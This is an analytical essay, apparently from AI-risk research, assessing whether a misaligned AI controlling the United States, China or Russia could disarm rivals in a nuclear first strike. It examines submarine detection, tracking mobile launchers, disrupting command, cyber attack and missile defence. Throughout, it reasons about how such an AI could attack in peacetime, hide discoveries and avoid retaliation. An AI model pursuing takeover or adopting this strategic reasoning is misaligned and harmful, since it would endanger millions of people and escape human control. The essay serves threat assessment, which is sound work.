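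An AI that took over the United States would inherit the most experienced submarine-hunting navy and its sensors near the exits from Russian and Chinese waters. It could assign every attack submarine to the hunt, while human admirals would want to keep many of them to protect aircraft carriers and supply ships. But it would still have to enter the bastions, and also find British and French submarines in the open ocean. If Britain and France each had one submarine at sea, a 95 per cent chance of finding each would give about a 90 per cent chance of finding both.

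An AI in control of China or Russia would have to search a much larger area for American submarines, of which eight or nine are normally at sea. But most of that water would be unguarded, and the AI could follow a submarine with less interference once it found one. Pimpale thinks it is unclear whether China or the United States would have the easier task. With known sensors, China's task looks harder because searching the open ocean depends mainly on satellites, which have the most trouble detecting deep submarines.

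### China's "Transparent Ocean"

China has the most ambitious public plans for undersea sensing. Horowitz describes its "Transparent Ocean" strategy as a network with five layers. The first four would be cabled seabed sensors, buoys that relay the sensors' data to the surface, ships and aircraft, and satellites. The fifth would be an AI system that combines the data from the other layers, which Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain."

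Much of this is still at the research or prototype stage. Horowitz concludes that China has the ambition to challenge American undersea power but not yet the capacity. He doubts that AI will make the oceans transparent, because communicating underwater is difficult. The network would be most useful near China's coast. It could help protect Chinese missile submarines and find American attack submarines near Taiwan, but seabed cables in the South China Sea would not find an American missile submarine in the middle of the Pacific.

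In 2017 Chinese researchers developed a superconducting magnetic sensor that could supposedly detect a submarine from 6 km away, and more recently they tested a quantum magnetometer carried by a drone. The Guardian notes that most reports of rapid progress in submarine detection come from China, and calls much of this "speculative". Detecting a known target in a test is also much easier than finding an unknown one. China has reason to exaggerate its abilities, since this might make American submarines more cautious, but it also has reason to keep its best method secret.

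Some Western experts have for years taken seriously the possibility that missile submarines could be found at sea. In 2015 CSBA, a Washington think tank, warned that new detection methods no longer relied on a submarine's noise. Mendenhall's *Fluid Foundations* questions the belief that submarines will always provide a secure deterrent. In 2020 a group at the Australian National University looked 30 years ahead (ANU School of Cybernetics, *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*, 2020). According to *Quantum sensors and vulnerable submarines*, a blog post, the group judged that the oceans were in most circumstances "at least likely" to become transparent. The post also quotes an American government review that found no credible near-term threat to missile submarines.

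These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the American review was about the near term, while the Australian group considered several decades, including methods that nobody had yet invented. If AI can do several decades of research in a few years, the Australian forecast becomes relevant much sooner. But that forecast, like Aschenbrenner's argument, depends on unknown inventions.

### A discovery outside the known methods

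Pimpale describes one possible method, which is to detect neutrinos from a submarine's reactor. The reactor emits perhaps 10¹⁸ of them a second, and they are so hard to stop that no shielding could hide them, but this also makes them very hard to detect. Super-Kamiokande in Japan, one of the best-known detectors, contains about 50,000 tons of water. However, physicists recently used a target of only 3 kg to detect neutrinos from a reactor, and Pimpale suggests that unproven quantum effects might make detectors far smaller still.

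Detecting a submarine's neutrinos from far away would be difficult. The 3 kg detector stood about 20 metres from the core of a commercial power station. The flow of neutrinos from a submarine 100 km away would be more than ten billion times weaker. Neutrinos from civilian reactors would also mask the submarine's. A single large power station 2,400 km away would send as many neutrinos to the detector as the submarine would, and the world has more than 400 power reactors. A detector that could sense the direction of each neutrino would help, but it would have extremely few neutrinos to work with.

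Any other discovery would face similar tests. The submarine would have to produce an effect measurable many kilometres away, even when moving slowly at depth. The effect would have to differ from those of waves, whales, ships and the seabed, and ideally be hard for a decoy to imitate. An AI might find such an effect in existing data. This would be the most dangerous case, because the AI could begin tracking submarines without building anything others would notice.

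Otherwise it would need new sensors in large numbers. Tests on its own fleet would be only a partial guide, because foreign submarines have different hulls and reactors and operate in different waters. Pimpale expects even satellites to take at least a year or two to put into service, and other countries could see the launches.

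## Whether a first strike could stop retaliation from land

An attacker that had found every submarine at sea would still have to destroy the missiles on land, which carry about 890 of Russia's deployed warheads and most of China's. These are in some ways easier targets, because sensors work far better through air than through seawater and silos never move. But mobile launchers can hide, and a government that sees an attack coming can fire its silo missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive.

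### Finding a launcher on the road

A mobile launcher is safe as long as its crew can move it without the attacker following. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani says the crew can choose when to move, so they can drive in short bursts at night or under heavy cloud, and they can stay in remote places. The attacker, Lalwani adds, has to watch every launcher deep inside the defender's territory while the defender does everything it can to interfere.

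Information about a moving target goes out of date quickly. A launcher driving at 40 km an hour can travel 10 km during a missile flight of 15 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 310 square km. If the last sighting was already an hour old when the missile took off, the circle is 25 times larger. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which makes the search area smaller, but it still grows fast as the sighting ages. Most unclassified studies assume the attacker would bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads, and an attacker who did this against many launchers would soon run out of warheads.

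AI could help by keeping the information current. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and software could sift them as they arrived. There would be plenty of images to train it on, since China parades its launchers through Beijing and photographs of them are public. Winter-Levy says this could dramatically shrink the area to be searched, and perhaps reduce the area to be attacked by orders of magnitude.

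The attacker must then keep track of the launchers it has found. Suppose it is following 100 of them and has a 99 per cent chance of keeping track of each one for an hour. After a day it will still be following about 79, unless it can find the others again. To have even a 50 per cent chance of following all 100 for a day, it must lose each one no more than about once in 3,500 hours on average.

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin, an arms-control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, examined both parts of the problem for China's DF-31 missile. Li assumed that China had about twenty DF-31s on launchers and no effective warning system. Li concluded that the United States had enough warheads to destroy all twenty if it knew where they were at the start of a war, even under assumptions that favoured China, such as every launcher already being on the move.

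But Li doubted that the United States could know where all the launchers were. It was then planning a network of radar satellites, and Li thought fairly simple countermeasures might keep the network from tracking them persistently. China had about 1.7 million km of roads at the time. Li estimated from photographs that a loaded DF-31 launcher weighed about 56 tonnes, just under the legal limit for ordinary Chinese roads. China may have accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range to keep the launcher light enough for those roads. Li concluded that neither country could be completely confident of an advantage.

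Since 2007 the numbers of weapons have shifted in China's favour. Li counted 3,066 American warheads on long-range missiles, and the United States now has about 1,770 deployed warheads of all kinds. China now has far more than twenty mobile launchers and has built a warning system. But sensors have also improved, so the attacker may need fewer warheads for each launcher.

In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald examined what it would take to track launchers by radar from space. Radar works at night and through cloud, but a satellite in low orbit soon passes out of view, so continuous tracking needs many satellites. MacDonald designed several satellite networks, ran repeated random simulations to see how well each would detect launchers, and then modelled attacks on an equal and on a weaker adversary. MacDonald estimated that the attacker would need 50 or more satellites,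 depending on the conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars.

MacDonald also found that the defender could defeat such a network with cheap or already available countermeasures, and therefore thinks radar satellites, present or future, are unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles.

If AI cut military costs tenfold, as Pimpale forecasts, the satellites might cost a few tens of billions of dollars, which a great power could easily afford. But lower costs would not make radar better at distinguishing a real launcher from a good dummy, so the attacker would also need better software or other sources of information, such as cameras, intercepted signals and spies. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage. Lalwani thinks a government would be less likely to attack satellites in peacetime, because that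 would be so provocative.

### What governments know and scholars don't

In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green think that most scholars, including Li, exaggerate how hard it is to find mobile weapons. They compare this to the search for Soviet air bases in the 1950s, when most analysts at RAND assumed that the Soviet Union was too large and secretive for the United States to locate its bombers. But American intelligence officers had interviewed more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, including prisoners of war and German scientists. These interviews and captured German photographs played a major part in choosing targets. Spy planes provided more information, and from 1960 satellites could photograph the whole country.

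The Soviet bombers were badly prepared as well as easy to find. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew the intelligence, noted in 1960 that the Soviet Union needed six to eight hours just to load its planes. His colleagues had assumed that Soviet commanders would not make such mistakes.

Later in the Cold War, the United States invested heavily in intercepting signals and other ways of tracking Soviet mobile missiles. Long and Green judge that these efforts were much more successful than outsiders realise. They do not say that an American first strike would have worked at any particular time, since an attacker needs more than good intelligence.

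Their argument is a good reason to distrust estimates based on satellites alone. A spy or an intercepted message may reveal where a launcher is going without anyone seeing it. An AI that took over a great power would also inherit that country's secret files, and could search decades of reports for habits that human analysts had missed. But a launcher, unlike an air base, will have moved a year after somebody finds it. The United States did badly in the one war in which it tried hard to destroy mobile missiles, against Iraq in 1991.

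### AI on the hiding side

Geist's argument that AI also strengthens deception applies to this search. An attacker's software learns to recognise launchers by their shape, heat, movements and radio signals. A defender can use similar software to find out which of these features give a launcher away, then build dummies that have them. The software can also plan false convoys and false radio traffic, which used to require many skilled people.

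Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 900 dummies. The attacker's software recognises 99 per cent of the real launchers and mistakes 5 per cent of the dummies for real ones. It will list 144 targets, 99 of them real. If better dummies fool the software half the time, the list grows to 549 targets and still omits one real launcher. The attacker could shorten the list by requiring stronger evidence, but it would then miss more launchers.

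The defender also controls much of the evidence the attacker can learn from. It can parade one version of a launcher and deploy another, or save its best deceptions for a war. The attacker can't easily train its software against a trick it has never seen.

This argument is strongest when the two sides have similar AI. If the AI-run state is years ahead, it may find flaws in decoys that the defender's software cannot detect, and the defender could not know this. Deception would still make the attacker less certain.

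### An attack in peacetime

An attacker needs to track the launchers only after they have left their garrisons. In a surprise attack during peacetime, it could treat them as fixed targets, like silos or airfields, and would have to search only for the few submarines at sea. Pimpale therefore considers an attack "out of the blue" the most feasible kind.

An attack on the garrisons would also need less visible preparation. To strike during a crisis, a state would first have to launch dozens of radar satellites, which its rivals could count. It would not need most of them to hit the garrisons, although it would still have to find the submarines and might want missile defences.

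Li expected China to send its launchers out when a crisis became dangerous. That plan is reasonable if a crisis comes before the war, as it usually does between human governments. A misaligned AI could attack when there is no crisis, and could even make concessions beforehand to keep things calm. The countries most exposed to such an attack are those that keep their forces at low readiness to save money and avoid accidents. China, which stores most of its warheads away from its missiles, is the clearest example.

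Still, some launchers may be away on exercises, and a crew with a loaded missile could fire from its garrison if warned in time. A threatened government could also keep a few launchers on the road every day, at random. An attacker that needed to destroy every launcher would then have to track the ones on the road, even if there were only ten.

### Accuracy and the number of deaths

Silos have no such protection from being found. They survive only if the attacking warhead explodes too far away or is too weak. The distance at which an explosion can destroy a silo grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, or explosive power:

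*distance* ∝ *yield*^(1/3).

The distance at which a warhead can destroy a silo grows with roughly the cube root of its yield, so doubling the yield increases that distance by only about 26 per cent. Improving accuracy helps much more. An attacker that halves its miss distance can use a warhead with an eighth of the yield, and one that cuts it to a tenth can use a thousandth. By this rule, the 0.3-kiloton warhead that Pimpale imagines landing 10 to 15 metres from a silo would be about as effective as a 300-kiloton warhead landing 100 to 150 metres away.

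This trend began long before modern AI. Pimpale mentions a secret American study from 1983, which found that the new, very accurate MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The study made generous assumptions, but it shows that silos were already becoming the easiest part of a large arsenal to destroy. AI might make guidance cheaper or a little better, but this would help an attacker much less than being able to find submarines.

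Smaller warheads would also kill fewer people. According to Lieber and Press, accurate delivery allows nuclear attacks that create almost no radioactive fallout. Most fallout comes from explosions close enough to the ground to draw up soil, and an accurate warhead can explode higher or be much less powerful. When China had only about twenty silos, they calculated that the United States had a more than 95 per cent chance of destroying them all and could do so while killing fewer than 700 people.

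Jan Lodal, a former Pentagon official, replied that no president would order such an attack, however few people it killed. In a passage that Long and Green quote, he adds that the challenge in modern warfare is finding targets, not hitting them once found. His reply is convincing about presidents, who would be thinking of the Chinese missiles outside silos. But it leaves open whether a low death toll would weaken political restraint once a government believed it could destroy those missiles too.

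Even a misaligned AI that did not care about human life might have a reason to spare its victim's cities. A government that has lost nearly all its weapons but few of its people still has a great deal to lose. If it fires its last few missiles, the AI-run state can destroy its cities in reply. Some leaders might therefore decide not to fire, and the AI would avoid retaliation even though some of the victim's weapons had survived.

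### The time available to launch on warning

A state that launches on warning fires its missiles before the incoming warheads can destroy them in their silos. To do this, its government must detect the attack, pass the evidence to its leaders, decide what is happening, send an order and fire the missiles. The missiles must then get far enough from their silos to be safe. These steps happen in sequence, so a delay in any of them leaves less time for the rest.

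The first US network of missile-warning radars, opened in 1961, gave only about 15 minutes' notice because its radars could not detect missiles beyond the horizon. Infrared satellites, which came into service in 1970, gave more warning because they could detect missiles soon after launch. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders might still have only minutes to decide.

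Leaders would have little time to spare. They would need roughly 19 minutes to respond, assuming that an alert takes four minutes to reach them, as the Pentagon believes of China's system, and that they need another 15 to understand the situation and choose a response, as Lieber and Press estimate for Russia.

| Where the attacking missile comes from | Approximate flight time | Time left to send the order and launch |
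|---|---|---|
| Another continent | 30 minutes | 11 minutes |
| A submarine 4,000 km away | 14 minutes | None: 5 minutes too late |
| A submarine near the coast | Under 10 minutes | None: at least 9 minutes too late |

Leaders could decide faster if they had agreed on a response in advance or were already expecting an attack. An attacker also has to hit hundreds of silos, and the defender has more time if more of the missiles come from far away. But the table shows why Pimpale regards disrupting launch on warning as the part of a first strike that depends least on AI. Submarines and missiles that could shorten the warning have existed for decades.

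Governments may also choose to wait before retaliating. President Reagan's 1981 directive on nuclear policy said the United States would not rely on irrevocably launching missiles on warning of an attack, although bombers could take off because they can be recalled. The policy was also meant to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty as to how we might actually respond". In 1997 an official on the National Security Council said American policy was to confirm nuclear explosions before retaliating. Pimpale thinks this is probably still the policy.

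The Soviet Union also preferred to wait, partly because its radars, far from the American missile fields, would have confirmed an attack too late to launch before warheads landed. Russia has since moved closer to launching on warning. A policy President Putin announced in 2024 allows Russia to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable information that a massive air or missile attack is crossing its border. A Chinese military document likewise permits a launch after China confirms an attack but before any warhead explodes.

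False alarms are the main reason for waiting. In 1980 a caller woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a second call that it was a mistake. In 1983 sunlight reflected from clouds triggered a false warning of a missile launch from a Soviet satellite. A government that remembers such cases may hesitate when the attack is real, especially if it comes during a quiet period and from a country that seemed friendly.

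This uncertainty is a stronger deterrent to a human attacker than to an AI. A 50% chance that Russia would launch its silo missiles in time would deter the human government in the earlier comparison of decision-makers, but not the AI that barely valued people.

### Blocking the order

An attacker might try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the crews, rather than try to strike before they can launch. The main obstacle is that large nuclear powers have many ways to send the order. Lalwani says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the American command system has more than 150 component systems, including satellites, radars, command centres and communications links. The US Air Force alone owns over 100, according to Shanahan, and many other military networks connect to them or could do so.

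Some command posts are very hard to destroy. Lalwani mentions bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI offers little help against them, because the difficulty is destroying them rather than finding them. The curvature of the Earth helps protect command aircraft by limiting how far away radar can detect them. AI might make it easier to track aircraft and mobile command posts, or to attack warning satellites, but the attacker would have to do this everywhere at nearly the same moment.

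If a government had five independent ways to send an order, and an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of blocking each one, the attacker would block all five only about 59 per cent of the time. A flaw shared by several networks would raise the attacker's chances. Governments try to avoid shared flaws by using different radio frequencies and software, and some of the equipment is not digital.

Yet a large number of systems also brings risks. Shanahan warns that an error in one AI model could spread through connected systems, and that people under pressure tend to trust machines too much. An enemy could use fabricated audio or video of political leaders to mislead the people who decide whether to retaliate. This might delay retaliation even with every command network working, if leaders spent their few minutes arguing about what was true.

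In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, though he thought indirect use in related systems was almost certain. By September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* had said that AI was already being integrated into nuclear systems. It called for every nuclear-armed country to review the dangers.

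Where that AI comes from could matter a great deal. Pimpale expects Russia to depend mainly on American or Chinese models, and notes that using another country's AI in Russia's armed forces would be a serious security risk. If a misaligned AI took over the United States, Russian officers might be relying on software that the AI understood better than they did, or on an earlier model related to it.

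### Retaliation without leaders

Killing a country's leaders or cutting off their communications does not necessarily prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. A commander who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country opens the letter and follows its instructions, which may be to retaliate. The commander needs no further message, so blocking communications cannot stop the retaliation. An attacker also cannot know what the letter contains.

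Russia's equivalent is Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to trigger retaliation automatically, but in other accounts a person makes the final decision. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), once someone had switched the system on, its sensors monitored for radiation, ground shocks and changes in air pressure from a nuclear explosion. If they detected an explosion on Soviet territory, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

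According to Pimpale, a retired Soviet officer named Danilevich said in an interview that planners briefly considered a fully automatic version but rejected it because the risk of accidental nuclear war was too great. The United States has delegated authority more simply. Schwartz and Horowitz note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan allowed others to order a launch in certain circumstances.

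China looks more exposed on this point because its Central Military Commission controls most of the warheads in peacetime. A missile brigade that lost contact with Beijing before receiving warheads could not retaliate, even if its commander wanted to. Central control makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it also gives an attacker more to gain from disabling the central command.

Threatened governments might now build fully automatic systems. Schwartz and Horowitz tested how British members of parliament and two samples of the British public respond to threats backed by such a system. Participants read about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia threatened NATO countries in different ways. They found explicit nuclear threats more credible than vague ones. Automation made explicit threats more credible or more effective in some comparisons, but the results were inconsistent.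 Members of the public also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the members of parliament did not.

The participants were judging whether a human government would carry out its threat, and automation makes that more likely because fear can't stop a machine from firing. An AI-run state would care at least as much about whether the machine could be fooled or disabled. An officer in a bunker might be confused, frightened or unwilling to fire. Software would remove those weaknesses, but a more advanced AI might understand software better than it understands a person. The Soviet compromise, in which machines detect the attack and a person decides, may therefore suit this scenario better than a fully automatic system.

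### Cyber attacks and broken encryption

Winter-Levy considers cyber attacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and the hardest to assess from outside. The networks almost certainly have flaws, and finding flaws is work AI can do. Pimpale agrees that AI would have its most direct effect here, because the task is almost entirely software and intelligence work, but adds that success would be very hard to guarantee.

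Defenders can use AI to look for the same flaws and repair them. An attacker would also probably need access to a network for a long time before using it, and each month would add to the risk of discovery. A victim that discovered the intrusion could raise its alert level and send out its launchers and submarines, which would make a first strike much harder.

Winter-Levy more modestly suggests that a cyber attack could delay retaliation. This would help the attacker to the extent that it could use the delay to destroy more weapons. If a launch order arrives 20 minutes late, missiles in silos may already have been destroyed, and mobile launchers may still be in their garrisons. An undetected submarine could still fire after a delay of 20 minutes or even a week. In the formula for surviving warheads given earlier, a delay mostly raises *d*, the share of weapons the attacker destroys, and has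 little effect on *b*, the share it permanently cuts off from orders. Cyber attacks could therefore be very useful, but almost only to an attacker that had already solved the other problems.

An announcement on 5 December 2026 has made people more worried about secure communications in general. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement doesn't name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American government's standards for post-quantum encryption, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers.

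The statement does not mention nuclear forces and gives no evidence on whether anyone could read, forge or block a nuclear order. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that three days earlier the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to switch to the new standards faster. These systems include many kinds of classified and military networks, so the advice does not reveal a flaw in any particular one. Even if a network does use weak encryption, an attacker would still have to get into it and deal with the other networks, the bunkers and the letters.

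The weaknesses had always existed in the mathematics, but nobody had publicly identified them before Anthropic and OpenAI tested their new models. The companies reported them to the US government and called for a faster change to safer standards, so other countries now know to change too. An AI-run state that made a similar discovery would have every reason to keep it secret, and its rivals would go on trusting their networks. If the AI had taken over the United States, it could also obtain the methods that the two companies are withholding, which would be useful against any government that had been slow to switch.

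## Whether missile defence could absorb what survives

If an AI-run state's first strike missed one submarine or a few mobile launchers, the state could still try to avoid retaliation by shooting down the missiles they fired. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of American defences against long-range missiles, divides a missile's flight into three phases, and a defence can try to stop the missile in any of them.

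During the boost phase, the missile's engines burn for three to five minutes, and their bright exhaust is easy to detect. The missile still carries all its warheads and decoys, so one hit destroys them all. But the interceptor has to be based near the launch site and launch almost immediately.

The midcourse phase begins when the engines stop. On a flight from North Korea to the United States, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which may give the defence time for several attempts to intercept them. But warheads are hard to tell from the other objects around them. Space has no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Discarded insulation and pieces of the rocket also travel with the warheads. A country can put the warhead itself inside a balloon, so that the defence sees only a group of similar balloons.

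In the terminal phase, the warheads enter the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 km. The air slows light decoys much more than warheads, but less than a minute remains before impact. Interceptors for this phase must be very close to whatever they protect, so covering a large country would take a great many sites.

The side launching the missiles chooses when and from where to fire them. It can fire them all together, so the defence faces every warhead at once. A submarine can fire from a direction that the defence's radars don't cover well, and a missile that travels part of the way around the Earth in orbit can avoid the usual routes. The AI-run state would have to prepare for all of these attacks before the war began.

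### How many get through

If the defence stops each of *n* incoming warheads with probability *q*, an average of *n*(1 − *q*) will get through. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping them all is *q*ⁿ.

If a defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of 20 warheads, two get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 20 is 12 per cent. If the chance of stopping each warhead is 99 per cent, the chance of stopping all 20 rises to 82 per cent. Even that defence would stop all 64 warheads from a single Russian submarine only about half the time.

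The American Physical Society says that such a defence gives decisive protection "only once it is nearly perfect", because one warhead over a large American city could kill a million people. An AI that did not value those people could accept a defence that was much less reliable. The defence that has a 12 per cent chance of stopping all 20 warheads has a 96 per cent chance of letting through four or fewer.

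These figures would be misleading if one fault could defeat the whole defence. Suppose the defence stops 99 per cent of warheads when it works, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy's decoys fool its sensors completely. Its chance of stopping all 20 warheads falls only slightly, from 82 to 78 per cent. But the average number that get through rises from 0.2 to 1.2, because there is now a 5 per cent chance that all 20 do. More interceptors that rely on the same sensors would not reduce this risk, and the AI-run state could not measure it without testing its defence against the real decoys.

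### The American interceptors

The United States has one system for defending its mainland against intercontinental missiles, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, with interceptors in Alaska and California. Pimpale counts 44 interceptors and gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. *Hubble, bubble, toil, and trouble*, an article on the website of the campaign group Space4Peace, cites a success rate of 57 per cent from an organisation that supports missile defence, and calls the test targets "highly contrived".

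Novelly (2026), in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, reports that motor problems delayed the Next Generation Interceptor, a planned replacement, by 18 months.

The United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defence over more than 65 years, mostly against intercontinental missiles. The American Physical Society concludes that nobody has shown any of the resulting systems to be effective against a realistic attack by such missiles. It expects the systems' capabilities to stay low for the next 15 years.

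Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists who co-chaired the study, considers a reliable shield against intercontinental missiles a fantasy, according to Space4Peace.

The study's conclusion is striking because the opponent is so weak. It examines whether the United States could stop one North Korean missile, or ten fired in quick succession, assuming each carries a single warhead that cannot manoeuvre. It leaves out Russia and China because their missiles would be harder to stop.

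### A full arsenal and a remnant

A defence with a fixed number of interceptors can fire more of them at each warhead when there are fewer warheads. The table shows what the 44 American interceptors could do in theory if each had an independent 55 per cent chance of success and there were no decoys.

| Warheads in flight | Interceptors for each | Average number that get through | Chance of stopping them all |
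|---|---|---|---|
| 1,596 (all of Russia's deployed ballistic-missile warheads) | Most get none | 1,572 | 0 |
| 64 (one Russian submarine) | One or none | 40 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 or 3 | 3.6 | 2% |
| 10 | 4 or 5 | 0.3 | 72% |
| 5 | 8 or 9 | Fewer than 0.01 | Over 99% |

These interceptors would make almost no difference against Russia's full arsenal, but they might save every city if a first strike left only five warheads to retaliate with. Even a small defence could therefore make a first strike more tempting.

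Missiles that survive a first strike may also be easier to intercept because their crews are disorganised. Launcher crews who have lost touch with their commanders might fire hours apart, so the defence could deal with a few missiles at a time. The crews would also be unable to coordinate their launches with attacks on the defence's radars. But a surviving submarine can fire all its missiles within minutes.

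The study of North Korea is relevant because ten missiles is about the number that might survive a fairly successful strike on Russia. Ten Russian missiles would probably be harder to stop than ten North Korean ones, since they would have more warheads and better decoys. If American defences cannot reliably stop the North Korean salvo, the last two rows of the table are much too optimistic.

### Better software and cheaper interceptors

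AI could help most with telling warheads from decoys. A warhead and a balloon decoy may cool at different rates or wobble differently, and software might detect this in radar and infrared measurements. It could also combine measurements from many sensors in the few minutes available. But it can only use differences that the sensors pick up, and decoy designers try to hide them.

Even good software might miss some warheads. If it recognises each real warhead 95 per cent of the time, it will recognise all 20 only 36 per cent of the time. If the defence fires only at objects the software identifies as warheads, its chance of stopping all 20 cannot exceed 36 per cent, however many interceptors it has.

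The AI-run state could instead fire at everything that might be a warhead, and cheaper interceptors would matter here. Firing six interceptors with a 55 per cent success rate at one object gives about a 99 per cent chance of destroying it. Doing this for the 64 warheads of a Russian submarine would take 384 interceptors. At the price given earlier of $91 million each, including a silo, they would cost about $35 billion, which a great power could afford now.

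If each warhead travelled with nine decoys that the software could not distinguish from it, the defence would need 3,840 interceptors, costing about $350 billion. At the future prices Pimpale estimates, they would cost about $92 billion. AI could therefore partly make up for weak sensors by making interceptors cheap enough to waste on decoys, although the other side could add more decoy balloons in response.

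An AI-run state could direct whole industries to build interceptors, though motor problems like those that delayed the Next Generation Interceptor could still slow production. To stop a salvo this large, its radars would also have to track thousands of objects and guide thousands of interceptors within about half an hour, and nobody has tested anything close to this.

### Golden Dome

The United States is already trying to build a much larger missile defence, now called Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025 to protect the country from attacks by Russia and China as well as by weaker states. The Pentagon's first aims are more modest. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that its priority was to stop a surprise attack on American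 leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation".

The Pentagon plans to link existing sensors and interceptors into one system by 2028 and to add newer technologies, such as directed-energy weapons, by 2035. Twelve companies are competing to design interceptors that would orbit the Earth. They have passed ground tests, and flight tests will begin in 2027. Guetlein told Congress that the Pentagon will not produce the boost-phase version if it cannot do so affordably (Defense One, 2026).

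Guetlein puts the cost of the whole system at $185 billion over ten years. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, or $448 billion without interceptors in orbit. Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, has given a range of $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

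These estimates differ so much partly because they are for different systems. The CBO had to invent its own design because the Pentagon had not shared the real one. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the CBO got its first briefing from the programme only in late September.

Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but the Pentagon requested almost all of the programme's 2027 funding through a special budget bill that may not pass. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that senators have proposed about $9.8 billion through the normal budget instead, and that Guetlein warned in August that the dispute was putting the programme at risk.

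Golden Dome therefore falls far short of the shield the president ordered. The CBO says even the $1.2 trillion system it designed for its own estimate could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. But an AI that took over the United States would control whatever defences had been built by then, and a system designed to stop a few North Korean missiles might also stop a few Russian missiles that survived a first strike.

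At a Senate hearing in September, Senator Angus King said that protection for the whole country seemed unlikely and asked, "who is protected and who isn't?" A human government would find that question very hard to answer in public. A misaligned AI could put its interceptors around the few places it needed most and leave the cities undefended. A defence for 20 sites would be much easier to build than one for 300 million people.

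### A hundred thousand interceptors in orbit

Pimpale's plan for catching what a first strike misses includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit and thousands on the ground. The interceptors in orbit could attack missiles during the boost phase, before they released their warheads and decoys. A Russian submarine usually carries 16 missiles, so for each one the defence would have 16 targets instead of 64 warheads and many balloon decoys.

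The main drawback of space-based interceptors is that nearly all of them would be out of range of a launch at any given moment, a problem called orbital absenteeism. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the CBO's explanation that an interceptor must orbit only about 300 to 500 km up to reach a missile in three to five minutes. A satellite at that height cannot stay over one spot, so the defence needs a constant stream of them passing over every possible launch site. The CBO's design has 7,800 interceptors so that 20 are always close enough to engage ten missiles, with two interceptors for each.

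That is one interceptor in 390. At the same ratio, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would keep about 256 within reach of a launch site, enough to fire two at each of 128 missiles, or 16 at each of the 16 missiles from one submarine. On these figures, Pimpale's constellation could plausibly stop one submarine's missiles, while most of those missiles would face only one interceptor from the CBO's constellation.

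Faster-burning missiles would leave fewer interceptors within reach. The area an interceptor can cover grows roughly with the square of the time it has. If the defence needs one minute to detect a launch and respond, shortening the missile's burn from four minutes to two reduces the interceptor's time from three minutes to one. The number of interceptors within reach would then fall by a factor of nine, from 256 to about 28.

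The constellation would also be expensive to maintain, because thin air at that altitude gradually drags satellites down and the CBO expects each to last about five years. At its estimate of $22 million per satellite, 100,000 would cost $2.2 trillion, and replacing a fifth of them every year would cost another $440 billion a year. The CBO expects launches to account for less than 5 per cent of the total cost if launch prices fall to $500 per kilogram.

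| Fall in costs due to AI | First 100,000 satellites | Yearly replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.2 trillion | $440 billion |
| Fourfold | $550 billion | $110 billion |
| Tenfold | $220 billion | $44 billion |

Pimpale says the constellation would fit well within a superpower's normal defence budget. That is believable if costs fall tenfold, but if they fall only fourfold, the constellation would be a heavy burden for a human government with other things to pay for.

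An AI-run state planning a single war might not need to pay for replacement satellites for long. It would have to assemble the constellation before the first satellites fell out of orbit, so finishing in four years would mean launching about 25,000 a year. After that, the system would have to work for only a day. The 20-year costs in the CBO's report are appropriate for a permanent shield but overstate the cost of preparing a surprise attack. Other governments would still have years of warning while the constellation was being built.

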